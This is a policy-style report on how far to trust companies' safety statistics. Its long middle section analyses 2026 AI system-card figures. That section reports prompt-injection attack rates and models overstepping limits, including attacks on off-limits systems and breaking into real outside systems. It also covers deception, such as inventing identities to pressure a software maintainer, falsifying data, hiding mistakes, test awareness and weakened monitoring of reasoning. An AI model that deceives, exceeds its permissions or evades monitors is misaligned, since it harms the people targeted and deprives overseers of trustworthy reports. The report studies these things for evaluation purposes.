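### Whether the choice of class is arbitrary

Different reference classes do give different answers:

| Reference class | Retained share | What "80% fewer" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges, from journals to government trials | 0.27 | 35% fewer |
| The seven developers, uncorrected | 0.4 | 47% fewer |
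| All Cochrane trials, barely significant | 0.63 | 64% fewer |
| Late-stage placebo trials, barely significant | 0.87 | 75% fewer |

The first row comes from DellaVigna and Linos's *RCTs to scale*, which compared academic studies of nudges, small changes meant to influence people's choices, with trials run by government teams. Nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 33% in the journal studies and by 8% in the government trials. Selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, explained about 70% of the difference. The last row comes from 178 trials in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020). The third row uses the same measure as the last, calculated from van Zwet and colleagues' estimates.

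The spread makes the choice of class important, and the most useful test is whether its claims went through the same selection as the new one. A figure that a company took from its own tests and publicised because it looked good is more like a published nudge study than a late-stage drug trial, where the sponsor has usually committed to an outcome in advance. For imaging software, the 86 algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed are a much better class than the seven developers. About half of those with a claimed AUC of 0.90 would keep at least 0.88 of their effect, so the typical result would be about 0.85. The general factor of 0.5 would give 0.70, which is far too low.

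A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer members. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because so few projects were left. The 2020 transport report suggests that 20 to 30 similar projects are enough, which is several times the number of comparable cases available for safety claims so far. Until there are more, a forecaster can write down the class before seeing the claim, try a second class, and report both answers. If both lead to the same decision, the choice of class doesn't matter. A forecaster who doesn't choose a class usually ends up accepting the claim in full, with a retained share of 1.

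### Companies that know the discount

If a regulator announced that it would raise every rate ratio to the power of 0.5, companies could square theirs before reporting them. A firm whose machines halve injuries would claim 75% fewer, and the discount would bring the claim back to 50%. Cantarelli and colleagues report the same worry about the Treasury's method, since project sponsors may submit lower estimates when they know an uplift will be added.

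Flyvbjerg doubted that reference classes would help much when people deliberately misstate figures. Kahneman thought they would, because the forecast comes from past outcomes rather than the sponsor's reasoning. Park takes the British results as support for Kahneman, and they do suggest that gaming hasn't cancelled out the uplifts so far. But a road's final cost eventually becomes public, which makes exaggeration easier to catch than in most safety claims.

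*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models the figure a company reports as its true quality plus some exaggeration, which grows with the weight the decision-maker puts on the figure. Some companies are better at exaggerating than others, so a regulator can't just subtract the same amount from every figure. An impressive figure could come from a safe product or from a skilled exaggerator, and the more the figure counts, the harder it is to tell which.

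Their illustration starts with a weight of 1, which would be right if nobody gamed the figures. Once companies respond, a regulator that keeps re-estimating the best weight might settle at 0.7. It would do better to commit to a lower weight, say 0.6, because companies would then exaggerate less and the figures would become more informative. The data would then justify 0.75, but the regulator would have to keep the weight at 0.6. On the log scale, that weight plays the same role as the retained share, so a regulator whose evidence supported 0.5 should announce slightly less and stick to it. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out penalties for false claims and later outside checks. Announcing a lower weight also matters only for people whose decisions companies care about, since a forecaster who keeps the discount private doesn't change what companies publish.

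Outside checks penalize exaggeration, which a fixed discount can't do. Suppose two firms both halve injuries, but one claims a 50% reduction and the other claims 75%. When a university team checks the records, the honest firm scores 1 and the other scores 0.5. Under the n/(n + 1) rule, the honest firm's next claim gets a retained share of 0.75 and the exaggerator's gets 0.5. This penalty discourages exaggeration only if firms expect someone to check.

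## Applying the discount to AI developers' safety figures

AI developers have reason to expect checks on their safety figures. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a report, called a system card, with each major model. They often let outside organisations test the model before release, and include the results in the card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a long series of tests, so many of its figures fit the retained-share formula. But scoring a claim also requires an outside test of both models for the same kind of harm, and only one of the claims below has had that.

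### Factual errors

OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a record of companies' claims. Both figures compare the same two models, but on a log scale the second reduction is only 63% of the first, so the choice of questions alone removed more than a third of the effect. Neither figure can be scored without an outside test on similar questions.

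Outside tests of factual accuracy measure something different. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs one called AA-Omniscience. Its overall index combines how much a model knows with how often it makes up answers, while its non-hallucination rate measures how often a model responds that it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on the index but 15th on the non-hallucination rate.

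A company can present the same change in a model as progress or decline by choosing the measure. In an invented example, model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines the other 15. Model B gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and declines 40. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, A scores 35 and B scores 30. But A gave a wrong answer to 25 of the 40 questions it didn't get right (63%), while B did so for 15 of 55 (27%). In September, Anthropic reported this kind of change, with Claude Mythos 5.1 declining to answer less often than Mythos 5 and so getting more questions right and more wrong.

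Reporting the best result from several settings can also inflate a score. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave the highest score a model reached at any effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. If five settings were equally good and each test had a chance error of one point, reporting the best of the five would add about 1.2 points on average. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that OpenAI doesn't always properly explain its tests in the Astra card.

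### Resistance to attack

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message so that an AI agent reading it does something its user didn't ask for. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks and Sol resisted 96.23%, so 94% fewer got through with Astra (0.21% against 3.77%). Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used a set of 1,810 attacks on both models and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, or 69% lower for Astra. The retained share is the log of Gray Swan's ratio between the models divided by the log of OpenAI's, which is ln(0.315) / ln(0.056), or 0.40.

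The two tests use different units because there is no agreed measure of exposure to attacks, like the miles used in road-safety research. OpenAI counts failures per query and Gray Swan counts them per 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would mean about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, and the score would be 0.44. This conversion is rough, since some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, but the score is close to 0.4 with or without it. Applying the general discount of 0.5 to OpenAI's claim would have predicted a 76% reduction, close to the 69% Gray Swan found.

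OpenAI's internal test probably favoured Astra, which may explain why the gain shrank. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red for the test. At OpenAI's own failure rates, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 44% of the time against Sol and 3% against Astra. Sol did better than this against Gray Swan's attacks, and Astra did worse.

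Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), found a similar effect in older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not in separate audits. Training it on a much less similar task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. So it matters whether a developer trained the model on anything resembling the test. OpenAI sometimes guards against this, as in one test of harmful requests where it took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

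Unlike the other drivers a self-driving car meets, attackers study an AI model to find its weak points. Gray Swan's attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them for Astra. Defences that developers reported as strong have often done worse under outside testing. The 8.5% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a determined attacker.

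Other resistance claims have no matching outside test. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests in its cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for Sol, or 79% fewer failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result to that date on Gray Swan's benchmark, but that is a ranking and doesn't give a failure rate.

Refusal rates also depend on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the next version of Astra before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with its external filters off, that rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. A company could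 truthfully have published a refusal rate of either nearly 0% or 100% for the same underlying model.

### Misbehaviour in pre-release tests

Developers also test whether a model breaks rules, deceives people or goes beyond its task. The Astra card includes outside tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
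|---|---|---|---|
| Serious overreach in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Harmful outcomes in office tasks, with default instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Working around a warning or barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted, off-limits system | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying research data | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacking outside targets in a simulated hacking exercise | AISI | – | 12% |
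| The same exercise, with internet use clearly ruled out | AISI | – | 0.4% |

Astra's rate of misbehavior ranges from 0% to 19% depending on the test, so no single figure describes it. Adding one restriction to AISI's instructions cut the rate from 12% (60 of 499 runs) to 0.4% (2 of 500).

OpenAI's launch post highlighted the zero in the fourth row, reporting that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. (The 55.4% in the card is for Sol at its maximum effort setting.) AISI tested for similar behaviour, models attacking things outside the exercise, and found it in 12% of Astra's runs. The formula can't score OpenAI's claim because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the card gives no result for Sol on AISI's test. OpenAI cautions that seeing no attacks in one test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

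Even within one of OpenAI's own tests, the gain depends on which version a company quotes. OpenAI published two versions of its office-task results. Astra caused 82% fewer harmful outcomes than Sol when neither model had instructions about when to ask for permission (3.4% against 18.8%), and 62% fewer with the instructions that users get by default. On a log scale, the smaller reduction is 57% of the larger.

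### Pre-release assessments and the 2026 incidents

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said that the model had shown a low level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a system it used for hacking tests. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one exercise, covering several companies' models, and found 10 runs in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet.

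Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In one run, it invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty". The code was never accepted, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic disclosed four other incidents between July and September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. By September Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

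OpenAI's assessment came closer. In July OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, and AISI traced 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions it catalogued to GPT-5.6 Sol. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, which the company published in September along with a plan for reporting such cases in future. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October.

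An incident shows that a failure rate is above zero and can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to test for. Most incidents can't show how high the rate is, and OpenAI gave its count of 19 without the number of tasks. The count also depends on how closely the company monitors its models. A developer that monitors everything will find more cases than one that monitors nothing, even if its models behave better.

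AISI did report the number of runs behind its count. Mythos 5 made such attacks in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%), while all the other models together did so in one of 79. That is reasonable evidence that Mythos 5 was worse than the others in this exercise, although some of them may have been less capable of such attacks. The 21% isn't a rate for ordinary use, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off developers' cybersecurity filters, and it accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour.

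An incident does not show that an earlier clean assessment was dishonest, because most assessments are too small to rule out rare events. OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks produced no cases at its highest severity level. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be 1 in 18,000, or 55 cases a week at a million tasks a week.

Researchers can recreate an incident to measure how often a model repeats the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated AISI's exercise and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in the simulation too. They saw similar but less prominent problems in models from several companies. AISI's 12% figure for Astra comes from a test it built after incidents of this kind, and OpenAI's planted-system test followed an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

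### Tests that models recognise

Unlike a mammogram, a language model can recognise that it may be in a test, and its written reasoning often mentions this. Apollo saw this in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the maximum effort setting. Given so much test awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates it measured were not substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour either way.

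If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them, its true rate of misbehaviour is twice the measured one. If it recognises 95%, the true rate is 20 times the measured one. So at the level of awareness Apollo saw, the true rate might be only double the measured one, unless the model also recognises tests without mentioning it.

Anthropic examines the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed test awareness shaping a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

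The direction of the discount isn't obvious. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and then attacked them. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against using a model's belief that nothing was real as a reason to discount its bad behaviour in a test. The July incident supports this advice, since the people involved were real.

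### Figures that expire

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its successor 75 days later, on 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after version 5.1. The insurance institute's study of Waymo came out about 18 months after the last crash it counted. If checking an AI model's safety figures took that long, a developer releasing models at this pace would have released about seven newer ones by then.

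Outside checks have to fit into the weeks before a release. SecureBio got access to the new Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. Sometimes there is no outside check. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so.

A newer version isn't always safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found the new models less resistant than earlier ones to attempts to get around their refusals, and adjusted the refusals to compensate. As with Epic's two sepsis models, a score for one AI model is weak evidence about its successor. A forecaster can count the old score as one past claim by the same developer, but not as a check of the new figure.

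### The case for trusting developers more

AI developers publish a good deal that makes them look bad, whereas Cruise never released its mileage. OpenAI's own card includes both the 12% from AISI and the 8.5% from Gray Swan, and reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in a test without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company evaluated. In September, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

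This is a good reason to trust a whole system card more than a carmaker's press release, but a weaker reason to trust the headline figure. OpenAI put the 0% in its launch post and the 12% deep in the card, so people who read only the announcement saw only the favourable figure.

Developers also argue that their tests exaggerate everyday risk, because they choose difficult cases and often switch off the safeguards that users would have. OpenAI says it built several tests around cases that existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent normal use. Astra's results support this, since its rate of serious overreach in simulated everyday coding was 0.063%, about 1/190 of its rate in AISI's hacking exercise.

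Building a test from prompts that an older model failed can also exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts at random, and the developer builds its test from the 100 that the old model failed. The new model will fail about 10 of them and appear to fail 90% less often. The bias would be smaller if both models tended to fail on the same prompts. A forecaster should therefore treat error rates from hard tests as too high for ordinary use, and gains on those tests as probably too large.

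### One claim through the whole discount

OpenAI's claim that Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol is one of the better safety figures because it comes with a definition, a comparator and counts. The claim is that, on coding tasks like those of OpenAI's own staff, Astra is 0.47 times as likely as Sol to take an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to (34 cases against 73). Allowing for chance alone, the interval around that ratio is about 0.31 to 0.70.

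The next step is to correct for flaws that outsiders have measured, but they have measured none here. The models' awareness of being tested doesn't explain the reduction, at least where they mentioned it. When OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model showed signs of this awareness, the reduction grew slightly, to 57%.

Detection is a bigger worry. OpenAI looked for misbehaviour by having another model judge the written reasoning, and it says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases and 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be 30%. If it were less than half as likely to catch Astra's cases as Sol's, there would be no reduction. OpenAI expects that a monitor could spot highly destructive actions without the reasoning, so the problem mainly concerns subtler cases. Without the two detection rates, a forecaster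 can only account for this through the general discount.

OpenAI now has one scored claim, the 0.40 for prompt injection, so the n/(n + 1) rule gives a retained share of 0.45. The expected ratio is 0.47^0.45 = 0.71, or 29% fewer serious cases, with a range from no reduction to the full 53%.

The estimate would normally rely on outside data at this point, but none of it fits. Apollo's falsification test measures how often models falsify data in one artificial research task, which is a different harm from overreaching in everyday coding. The test gives a ratio of 0.005, based on 17 cases in 10,000 runs for Astra and 36 in 100 for Sol. Averaging that ratio with the discounted claim, weighting each by its precision, would produce a reduction of about 95%, but it would be a mistake because the formula assumes that both numbers measure the same thing.

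The 29% estimate is enough to choose between the two models, since Astra looks better over nearly the whole range. It doesn't help a company decide whether to let Astra work unattended, because that depends on the absolute rate. At 34 in 54,218, a team that gives it 500 tasks a day should expect a serious case about every three days, or more often if the monitor missed some. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The same estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point for the new model, but with a wider range.

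### Promises with dates

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the work 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. The pledge excluded later purchases, so it would shrink as a share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that its computing budget had never come close to 20%. This report does not score the pledge, because that would need a full account of how much computing power the work received.

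OpenAI's four-year goal isn't due until July 2027, so it has no slip ratio yet. The median slip ratio of 3.3 would put completion in late 2036, and a research problem could easily take longer than the products behind that figure. OpenAI's statement in September, 38 months into the 48, makes success on time look much less likely than the one-in-eight chance suggested by other companies' promises. There is no agreed test for when the problem counts as solved.

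Anthropic's goal is a little easier to test. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If the deadline is the end of 2027, the company had 32 months to meet it, and the median slip would move the date to early 2034.

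Whether Anthropic meets the goal will depend on what counts as "most". Anthropic has already tried a suitable kind of test, in which one group gave a model a hidden objective and four teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, but all four were looking for the same problem. It would take about 30 different planted problems to distinguish a method that finds three-quarters of problems from one that finds half, and the test would be more convincing if people outside Anthropic planted the problems.

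## What regulators require of company figures

American regulators mostly let companies decide how to calculate their safety figures. Federal and state agencies collect crash reports, punish some false statements and review certain products before sale, but no federal rule required Tesla to publish the data behind its "10x safer" claim.

### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes under a Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, sets out the current rules. The 106 companies named in the order have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The rule applies if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies whose cars drive themselves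 must also report tow-aways within five days and many lesser crashes once a month.

None of the companies has to report how many miles its vehicles drove. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA in April to require every company's monthly mileage, broken down by location. It also asked for a single record per crash and a ban on redacting whole crash descriptions.

NHTSA turned down the mileage request in May. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for defects, not a way to compare one company's technology with another's, and said requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to companies' work. It can still ask for mileage during an investigation. On redactions, it said federal law stops it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential.

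That is a reasonable way to look for defects. If several cars drive into the same kind of obstacle, NHTSA has grounds to investigate regardless of their mileage. The argument about extra work is weaker. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours and that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the whole order. If a monthly mileage report also took two hours, the 110 companies NHTSA expects to cover would spend 2,640 hours a year on it, an increase of 14%. That is less than half of the 5,639 hours NHTSA says it saved by dropping some of the order's paperwork.

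Carmakers that sell to the public might need longer, because some learn a car's mileage only when it visits a dealer. But MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for the US government, pooled dealer and telemetry records from several manufacturers and got results consistent with earlier studies of driver-assistance systems.

In a June letter posted on Senator Edward Markey's website, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to also require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and incidents that don't end in a crash, such as obstructing an emergency vehicle. They also wanted companies to disclose the data and method behind any safety figure they publish, which would let NHTSA test the figure itself. They objected that a company can comply fully with the order while misrepresenting its safety to the public. NHTSA had already said in May that marketing was outside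 the scope of its notice and that independent verification wasn't necessary for now.

Congress could require companies to report mileage without NHTSA's agreement. In February a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the bill would replace NHTSA's order with a national crash database and make manufacturers report the total miles driven with an automated driving system engaged, every quarter for at least five years. Automated driving systems don't include Level 2 driver assistance, so the bill wouldn't reveal the mileage behind Tesla's claims for FSD in customers' cars. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin describes a rival bill that would also require data on injury crashes and on unplanned stops that affect police, ambulances or public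 transport.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and to write performance tests for driverless cars. Officials want to finish the tests before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A test can show that a car stops for a school bus, but not how often it crashes. According to the regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, NHTSA will also look for metrics to track safety outcomes, which would be more useful for checking a company's figures.

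### Evidence behind advertising

When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the questions to the FTC. Under a policy from the 1980s, the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company must have those tests. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do and how much it would cost to test the claim.

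The FTC applied this standard to Workado's AI detector, but by May 2026 it had brought no enforcement action against Tesla, and it declined to comment on the company's statistics. The standard doesn't require a company to publish its evidence, so outsiders may learn nothing unless the FTC investigates. Even enforcement may reveal little. Texas, for example, settled with Pieces without publishing a measured error rate.

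California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has more power over Tesla's marketing because it licenses the company to make and sell cars in the state. It accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a sentence on its website about trips that needed "no action" from the person in the driver's seat. An administrative law judge agreed in November 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. The department accepted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to fix the problem (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

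Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*). The contested marketing dated from May 2021, so the remedy took nearly five years. It covered only names and descriptions, not Tesla's crash statistics.

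### Forecasts and puffery

Investors have had less success. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the shareholder lawsuit over Musk's statements about self-driving. One reason, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), was that she treated his predicted timelines as forward-looking statements, which US securities law protects if the company attaches meaningful warnings or if investors can't show that the speaker knew they were false. She classed vaguer statements, such as that the cars were "superhuman" or "absurdly safe", as puffery because nobody could verify them.

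An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges took Musk to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it. A Level 2 crash rate measures roughly that, but Tesla's "10x" slogan sounds like a different claim. In January, the court refused to rehear the case.

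Car buyers have got further in court, at least with statements about the present. In *Mendoza v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California held that a buyer could sue over Musk's remarks that engineers had more or less solved autonomous driving and that Autopilot probably drove better than a person. Another judge let a group of buyers sue together over statements that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving and that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within a year (Tushnet, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). Neither ruling decided whether Tesla had misled anyone. Tesla has appealed against the second, arguing that the plaintiff didn't present enough evidence that buyers had seen the statements (Mealey's, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim*, 2026).

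These rulings give companies a reason to be vague. Calling a car "superhuman" carries less legal risk than publishing a rate ratio and a method, but only the rate ratio can be checked. This legal risk may be growing. Cooley (2026), another law firm, counted 7 investor lawsuits over AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025.

### Penalties for misleading safety information

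American law already punishes false reports to regulators. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty under its 2024 consent order with NHTSA for not reporting that its car had dragged a pedestrian. It later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Both penalties concerned its account of that one crash, not its claim of 65% fewer collisions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further, making it a crime for a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold required information. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also restricts marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no company has yet faced these penalties. A safety figure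 that appears only in an advertisement might fall outside both rules, because the company hasn't given it to the government and it might not imply that the car drives itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers also may not misstate whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI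 denied the allegation.

Most of the figures in system cards fall outside SB 53. OpenAI's claim of 53% fewer serious flags, for example, is about everyday coding. Anthropic's "very low" rating of misalignment risk is closer to the law's subject, but the good-faith exemption would probably protect the company if it reached the rating honestly and later raised it.

### Declared accuracy and evidence from use

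The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to state each system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They will also have to collect data on how the system performs after sale. A company that gives regulators misleading information could face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that existing safety laws cover. Companies will largely choose their own accuracy measures, and most will assess their own compliance. But a hospital or employer using one of these systems will at least have a written figure to compare with its own results.

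The FDA reviews the accuracy of software that it regulates as a medical device before the software is sold. In April 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to pass its review. By then Epic's sepsis model had reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Since late 2024, FDA guidance has also explained how a developer can agree a plan for future updates with the agency in advance, including the tests each update must pass. This is close to registering a study's method before seeing the results.

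The FDA requires much less after a product goes on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but usually don't have to publish how accurate it is in ordinary use. CAD had been on sale for 17 years when Lehman and colleagues showed that it wasn't finding more cancers. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

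Few of these rules would have applied to a figure like Tesla's:

| Rule | Would it have covered "10x safer"? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | No, marketing is outside it | In force, without mileage |
| FTC's evidence standard | Yes, if the FTC chose to act | In force, no action against Tesla by May 2026 |
| California DMV's advertising rules | Only if the wording implied that the car drives itself | Tesla complied, then sued |
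| US securities law | Only if investors could show that executives knew it was false | Investors lost their appeal over Musk's earlier statements |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Only if Tesla gave the figure to the government | Full system due in late 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | No, it covers catastrophic AI risks | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act's accuracy rules | No, cars come under separate EU rules | Postponed to December 2027 or later |

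### Whether to apply a set discount

A regulator could instead leave the company's figure as reported and apply a discount set in advance when deciding on a permit or a purchase. It would raise every claimed rate ratio to a fixed power, such as 0.5. The British Treasury's optimism-bias uplifts similarly adjust cost estimates for public projects.

The seven developers' record supports applying some discount. A published rule would also treat rival companies alike and make the discount harder for a company to negotiate down in private.

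However, the seven developers' scores run from about zero to just above 1, so a single discount would be wrong for most companies. A bigger problem is that a fixed discount affects only companies that publish a figure. Waymo would lose half the effect of a claim that turned out to be accurate, while a competitor that published nothing would be unaffected. The court rulings on puffery already give companies one reason to avoid publishing numbers, and a fixed discount would add another.

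A better rule would start with a default discount and reduce it as the company made its figure easier to check:

| What the company provides | Retained share |
|---|---|
| No figure, or a figure without exposure data | 0 |
| Exposure data and counts of harm, by place and period | 0.5 |
| A method registered before the data come in | Add 0.15 |
| Records open to outside checkers | Add 0.15 |
| A finished outside check | Replace the discounted claim with an average of the two, weighted by precision |

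The 0.5 is the forecaster's general midpoint. The two additions are guesses, and the evidence on registration is mixed. Late-stage drug trials keep most of their effect, but among highly cited company trials, those with published protocols reported favourable results no less often than those without.

A retained share of zero is harsh, but the company can raise it by releasing data it already has.

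The robotaxi figures from 2023 show how the rules differ. Waymo claimed 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers, and Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions. Waymo had released its mileage and data but hadn't registered its method in advance, so its figure would get a retained share of 0.65. Cruise hadn't released its mileage by city and year, so its figure would get zero.

| Rule | Waymo's claim becomes | Cruise's claim becomes |
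|---|---|---|
| Accept in full | 55% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Fixed discount of 0.5 | 33% fewer | 41% fewer |
| Discount that falls with disclosure | 40% fewer | No reduction |
| Later outside evidence | 68% fewer | Probably more crashes than human drivers |

A regulator comparing the published figures would have ranked Cruise ahead of Waymo, although the two companies counted different kinds of crash and a careful regulator would have corrected for that first. A fixed discount would have kept that order, because it shrinks every claim by the same proportion on the log scale. It also never turns a claimed benefit into a harm, so if a city required only that robotaxis be no worse than human drivers, Cruise would have passed however large the discount was.

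Under the third rule, Cruise's expected rate ratio would have been exactly 1, so a city would have had to require some improvement to keep Cruise out. Waymo's figure would still have been too low until the IIHS study came out in July 2026. Averaging that study's result with the discounted claim, each weighted by its precision, gives an estimate of 65% fewer crashes.

The third rule still gives a company whose cars crash more often than human drivers a reason not to publish its record, because it would get a rate ratio of 1 by publishing nothing and a worse one by publishing. Only compulsory mileage reporting, which NHTSA declined to add in May, would fix that. If NHTSA had required it from 2021, IIHS could have calculated crash rates for Cruise and Zoox in the same study as Waymo's.
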